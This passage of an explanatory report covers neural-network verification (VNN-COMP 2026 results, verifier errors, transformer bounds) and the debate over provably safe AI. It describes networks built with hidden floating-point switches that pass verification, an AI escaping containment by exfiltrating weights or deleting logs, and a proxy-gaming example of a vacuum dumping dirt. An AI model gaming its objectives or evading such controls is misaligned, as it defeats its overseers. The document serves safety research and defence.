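These proofs concern the advice given by a network designed for aircraft, and do not show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

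### What verifiers can handle in 2026

ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, in which three of the 13 tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of the first property in the table. Part of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which all three tools used.

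The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because some questions about that network allow only one pixel to change, and some of the competition's image-generating networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Memory also limits verification, because the standard tools must fit all their bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits this work across several processors,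 using methods adapted from the training of large models.

Image classifiers show how much remains out of reach. One set of test networks had special training to make robustness easier to prove. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs:

| Photographs and ε | Classified correctly | Correct and proved robust | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
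| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Provably robust networks are currently much less accurate than ordinary ones, which correctly classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs. A drone maker would have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images in exchange for protection against very small changes to the picture.

Results for controllers are more encouraging, because their inputs are often a few physical quantities. One set of 12 verification problems concerns networks that mark which states of a machine are safe. To prove such a network correct, a verifier must show that every state the network marks as safe satisfies the safety limits, and that the machine stays within the marked states. The proof covers the machine's whole range of states, so a designer could use the network to help decide when a runtime monitor must switch to its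 fallback. Three tools solved all 12 problems, finding six networks correct and six faulty, but the machines have only two to six state variables.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Isabelle checks every step of the seL4 proofs, but the competition does not yet require verifiers to produce a proof that another program can check. Users therefore have to trust that the verifier is sound. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

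Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a new tool, gave 955. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples, so these counts include errors other than false proofs. They may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and learn of a mistake only when another tool finds a counterexample.

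Test problems with known answers can help reveal errors in verifiers. One set turns 100 random 3-SAT problems into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Half the problems have a solution and half do not, so the organisers know the correct result for each one. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed other networks whose robustness they could work out in advance, and used them to find several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug in popular verifiers.

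### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a sound verifier may prove something about the wrong calculation. Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the drone's computer rounds after almost every step. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from one run to the next.

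These differences are normally tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal, but an attacker can magnify their effect. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such sums as hidden switches. The network behaves well in exact arithmetic and passes verification, but on a computer with a particular precision or order of addition, the switch flips and the network's decisions change. The attack misled every verifier tested.

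The attacker has to design the network and know something about the computer that will run it. A dishonest supplier could do both. The drone's maker might verify the network, sign its weights and run it on seL4 without noticing the switch. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a possible solution.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind. Given 15 minutes per problem, the verifiers reached no conclusion on most of them, and 3% of their verdicts were wrong.

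### How far the methods reach towards language models

Large language models are transformers, networks that use self-attention to relate the words in a text to each other. The two image-classifying transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains that tight bounds are harder to find for self-attention, which multiplies uncertain values by each other, than for ordinary layers, which multiply them by fixed weights. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved these bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* and verified many cases that earlier methods could not.

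*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to certify that very small changes to the numbers representing a text inside GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would not change the model's next word. The method succeeded for 40% of samples at a distance of 0.002. A less cautious setting gave 54%, but testing showed that some of those certificates were false. Tests found no false certificates with the cautious setting, although its safety margin depends partly on such tests.

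Small numerical changes also correspond poorly to the ways people alter a text. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if it changes every word. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a full mathematical definition of robustness for text as an open problem.

One VNN-COMP benchmark shows a way around this. Its designers generated many paraphrases of sentences such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model converted each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew a box around the resulting points. Verifiers had to prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters assigns every point in the box to the same class. Such a network could screen messages before they reach a larger model. However, the proof does not cover the language model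 that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Other researchers aim for a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rigorous bounds on the probability that a model behaves unsafely.

### No formula defines a pedestrian

Researchers could write the ACAS Xu properties because distance, direction and speed are numbers with a known meaning. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the network give the same answer for a given picture and for any picture whose pixel values differ slightly from it.

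Robustness is a much weaker requirement than correct perception. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture is robust at every distance. If a network misses a pedestrian in one photograph, a robustness proof for that photograph shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every photograph within the proven distance.

Even when the network's answer is correct, the proof covers very few of the changes that matter. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. With ε = 2/255, each can take up to five values, so one proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with over 2,000 digits, but they all look much the same to a person. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 2/255, and the proof no longer applies. A larger ε does not solve this, because the region it defines eventually includes pictures that should get a different answer.

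Some researchers describe the allowed changes in physical terms instead. The MetaRoom test in VNN-COMP checks whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. This is closer to what a robot encounters, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another test used a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers joined the steering network to a second network that generates runway pictures from the aircraft's position and heading. They could then state a property in terms of position and heading, and verify both networks together. The proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate, so it doesn't cover heavy rain if that network never learned to draw a runway in those conditions.

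### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that engineers may not need a formal specification for the learned component, because they can specify the whole system instead. For example, they can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, without mentioning pixels or how the car recognises anything. Seshia and colleagues also suggest inferring a specification of the component from its behaviour, which can help testers even if it is only approximate.

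The delivery drone's system-level requirement might be never to land within five metres of a person. Engineers can test this in a simulator, where the program knows where every simulated person is. To prove it for the real drone, they would also need a mathematical model of its surroundings. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant features of a busy street. A model that allows for everything would also produce many false alarms, such as a crash caused by a car moving in a way no car can.

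They therefore propose that designers identify assumptions about the surroundings that are sufficient for safety, and that the system check those assumptions while it runs. Runtime monitors already do this for simple physical quantities such as wind speed. But any proof about people on the lawn would probably also assume that the network detects everyone within a certain distance. The drone cannot check that assumption with the same network, because the network's output does not include the people it has missed.

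## The dispute over provable safety for AI systems

Engineers can prove that a kernel isolates its components or that a small network always brakes near a wall, but nobody has proved that an advanced AI system will not harm people. Some researchers think such proofs are possible and that very capable AI will be too dangerous without them. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world or define harm precisely enough for such a proof, although many of them would welcome more verified software.

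### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest version of the argument. Tegmark is a physicist who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, and Omohundro is a computer scientist. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, and they assume that some of it will be hostile or will work for hostile people. Their argument has four premises:

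1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
2. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker has only 300 lines of code, so people can safely use a proof written by an AI they distrust.
3. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a hostile one will use it.

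They conclude that people need technology whose safety has a proof, and that no other approach can guarantee control of AGI.

The third premise relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so either every possible run is safe or at least one is not. The argument holds for a formal description of a computer, but some violations are possible in principle and too unlikely to matter in practice. For example, nobody can prove that an outsider will never read an encrypted message, because the outsider might guess the key. With a 128-bit key and a billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 10²² years. Cryptographers therefore prove weaker statements about how much work an attack requires. The argument also shows only that nothing other than proof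 would provide certainty, not that the safety proofs people want exist.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, draws a different conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It presents a proof that extends their logic to AI, and uses the proof to support continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the proofs. Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof before doing anything. A graphics processor would not run a program without a proof, and a drone would not fly without one. Each device would enforce a set of rules called a provable contract, and further contracts would control how people could change the rules, for example by voting.

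Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the processors running it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat several barriers.

Most of the programs on this hardware would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run a learned algorithm just as efficiently. An AI could extract the algorithm using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, and rewrite it as code with a proof. They give no example of a large language model converted this way. They acknowledge that an AI might already have to be an AGI to turn all its own knowledge into code,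 and that could be too late, so they also suggest having a separate AI study the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, some with weaker guarantees. Its 17 authors, who include Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Seshia, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors also compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, before better engineering theory reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

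A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Each can be weak or strong:

| | For the delivery drone | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
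| World model | How the drone, the wind and nearby people can move | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The drone almost never lands within five metres of a person | The intuitions of human judges | A formal definition of every relevant harm |
| Verifier | Checks each planned landing | Ordinary tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

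A world model lets the specification describe what happens to people instead of what the network outputs. The network can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each decision before the drone acts.

Because people are too complicated to predict exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. Suppose the drone cannot stop during the last four seconds of its descent. If people can move at up to 2 m/s, everyone must be at least 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 metres away when those four seconds begin. If people can sprint at 8 m/s, the distance is 37 metres, and few gardens are large enough. A more realistic model can therefore make the drone safer but much less useful.

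### Calculating a probabilistic guarantee

A designer who is unsure which world model is right can use several. In the simplest case, let wᵢ be the probability that model i is right, and let rᵢ be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm if it is. Then:

Probability of harm ≤ w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

For one landing, the numbers might be:

| Model of the wind | Probability that it is right | Limit on harm, per million landings | Contribution |
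|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gusty | 0.099 | 100 | 9.9 |
| Violent turbulence | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |

The total is 20.8 per million, or about one harmful landing in 48,000. Nearly half of this comes from the least likely model. If violent turbulence really had a probability of 0.01, the total would be about 110 per million, even though every proof would still be correct. If nobody could justify any probabilities for the models, the designer would have to use the worst limit, one in a hundred. The total would not include a hazard missing from all three models, such as a kite string.

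Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for errors that build up over time. Suppose someone proves that a system is safe for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A drone that makes ten decisions a second takes 6,000 steps in a ten-minute flight. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.4% for one flight but only 55% across 100 flights. The real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

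The designer would normally have to estimate ε from observations. To be 95% confident that ε is at most one in a million, the designer would need to observe about three million steps without a modelling error, or 83 hours of flight. Those flights would also have to resemble future ones, and an attacker could look for conditions in which the model fails. The guarantee therefore still depends partly on the kind of testing it was meant to improve on.

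Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup, much as in runtime assurance. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, which reduces n, and shutting it down or putting it in a safe mode if nobody can verify it again.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into trying this approach, with David Dalrymple as the first programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan for researchers to build a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Six other teams would study how to connect the technical work with law, ethics and public values.

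ARIA also planned to develop the machine learning that the approach needed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a June 2025 call for a single team to lead this work, with a budget of £18 million. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained in November that the last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary capabilities seemed likely to arrive without a dedicated team.

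ARIA instead expanded the work on the platform and shifted the programme towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, became programme director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had earlier managed HACMS.

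ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also reviews new proposals every quarter.

Keystone, one of the funded projects, concerns the software that runs large language models for many users at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes two dangers: an attacker might make the service unavailable, or a fault might break the isolation between customers whose queries share a graphics processor. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the next token (a word or part of a word) is a defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. A proof could show that the server computes this function correctly and keeps customers' data apart.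 It would not show that the model's advice is safe to follow.

ARIA's decisions support the prediction that AI would learn to write proofs. They provide little evidence about world models, because the new projects concern software and hardware, which engineers can describe far more precisely than a busy street.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world accurate enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees about real events.

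Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing computer, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If perfect software removed that fifth and nothing else changed, about 40% of missions would still fail.

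Biology is much harder to model. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a new virus is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection can last for years. A simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers' map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

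In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws behind everything people ordinarily experience, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. He also argued that people don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This argument works well for a lock or a processor, but less well for the people around a machine, because engineers can't design them to be easy to verify.

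Dalrymple and colleagues accept that knowing the laws of physics is not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, but they reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps regulators and outside critics challenge the assumptions, which may still be false.

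Their most interesting reply is that an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to escape human control, so if it could do that, the world must be predictable enough to model. But such an AI needs only one plan to work and can correct it when something unexpected happens, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try before it tries any.

### Specifying harm

Dickson also doubts that anyone can define harm. A chatbot's answer might mislead people only after somebody repeats it in a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Proving that an answer is harmless would require defining misinformation and predicting who will read the answer and what they will do with it.

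Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is difficult. They consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, which avoids having to predict the advice's consequences. But enforcing that requirement takes a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but a capable AI may satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might dump out its dirt so that it can clean it up again.

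Their main reply is that many useful specifications are much narrower. They discuss two versions of a safety guarantee for DNA synthesis. In the ambitious version, an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any DNA sequence stays below a set limit, which requires the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing. In the modest version, a synthesizer provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could specify this as a check against a list, although it would not stop a dangerous sequence missing from that list. Dickson's objection is strong against the ambitious version but much weaker against the modest one.

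They also expect AI to help with specifications, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers. People could then choose the answer they want. This could expose many mistakes, but only where the proposals disagree.

### Connecting a proof to a machine

Like Fetzer in 1988, Dickson points out that a proof about a program is not a proof about a physical device. The practical problem is worse when people have reason to distrust the device's owner. A laboratory might show an inspector a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer, but the inspector would still have to confirm that the machine in the room matched the one in the proof and had no hidden circuits. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer at all.

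Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs without much mutual trust, and compare this to verifying nuclear treaties. Dickson, however, expects such proofs to need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would probably resist and which could create security risks of their own.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase its secret keys. Other machines could then refuse to cooperate with any device that had lost its keys. They mention Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors, as an early step. In 2018, researchers extracted secrets from SGX using an attack related to Meltdown, so the existing technology falls well short of the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that someone could deliberately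 trigger the erasure to disable a machine.

### Verifying infrastructure without verifying models

Many people on both sides agree that verified software would make AI safer even if nobody verified the models. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* accepts that a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world, and still recommends using proofs to strengthen infrastructure. One example it gives is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. A researcher trying to contain an untrusted AI may depend on SSH, and a flaw in it could let the AI or a thief get around every other protection.

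*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several similar uses. Verified network equipment could limit how much data an AI agent can send out. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte of model weights over that connection would take 1,000 days, whatever the AI or an intruder tried. Verified boundaries could also keep agents that share a computer from interfering with each other, and verified logs could prevent an agent from deleting the record of its actions.

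Like seL4's isolation, these measures would not stop an agent from causing harm through the channels it is allowed to use, and a thief might still carry the weights out on a disk.

The need for such protection has grown because, as Anthropic notes, AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. Dickson supports verifying the code behind power stations and water treatment plants. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work, and thinks developers who built only verified tools instead of general AI would lose to competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce that disadvantage by reusing specifications and proof methods, so that each new system costs less to verify.

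In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), it examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. This is a separate and more modest goal than proving that a model will behave well.

Some researchers still want to verify the models too. The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presents methods for certifying that language models write secure code or avoid catastrophic conversations. It argues that these certificates generalise better than ordinary benchmarks or red-team tests. Their value will depend on which conversations they cover and the definition of catastrophe they use.

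### What AI-written proofs have changed

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI could not yet verify programs without human help but might soon learn to. Omohundro later told Dickson that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. The proofs about Signal and the 123 software libraries show that this optimism was largely justified. The effort required for proof is now a much weaker reason to leave important software unverified.

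These results are consistent with Dickson's view, since he accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. He expected the main difficulties to be modelling the world and writing specifications, and doubted that even an AGI would overcome them quickly, because human experts have already spent decades on them. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds distinguishes difficult problems from merely expensive ones. Proof was mainly expensive for much ordinary code, and AI has made it cheaper, but defining harm is difficult, and more computing power may not solve that.

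ARIA's call for proposals states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs, because a proof assistant can check them, but not of world models and specifications, which AI can also draft. If an AI wrote a world model in which people near the delivery drone never run, someone would have to find the mistake by comparing the model with how people actually behave.
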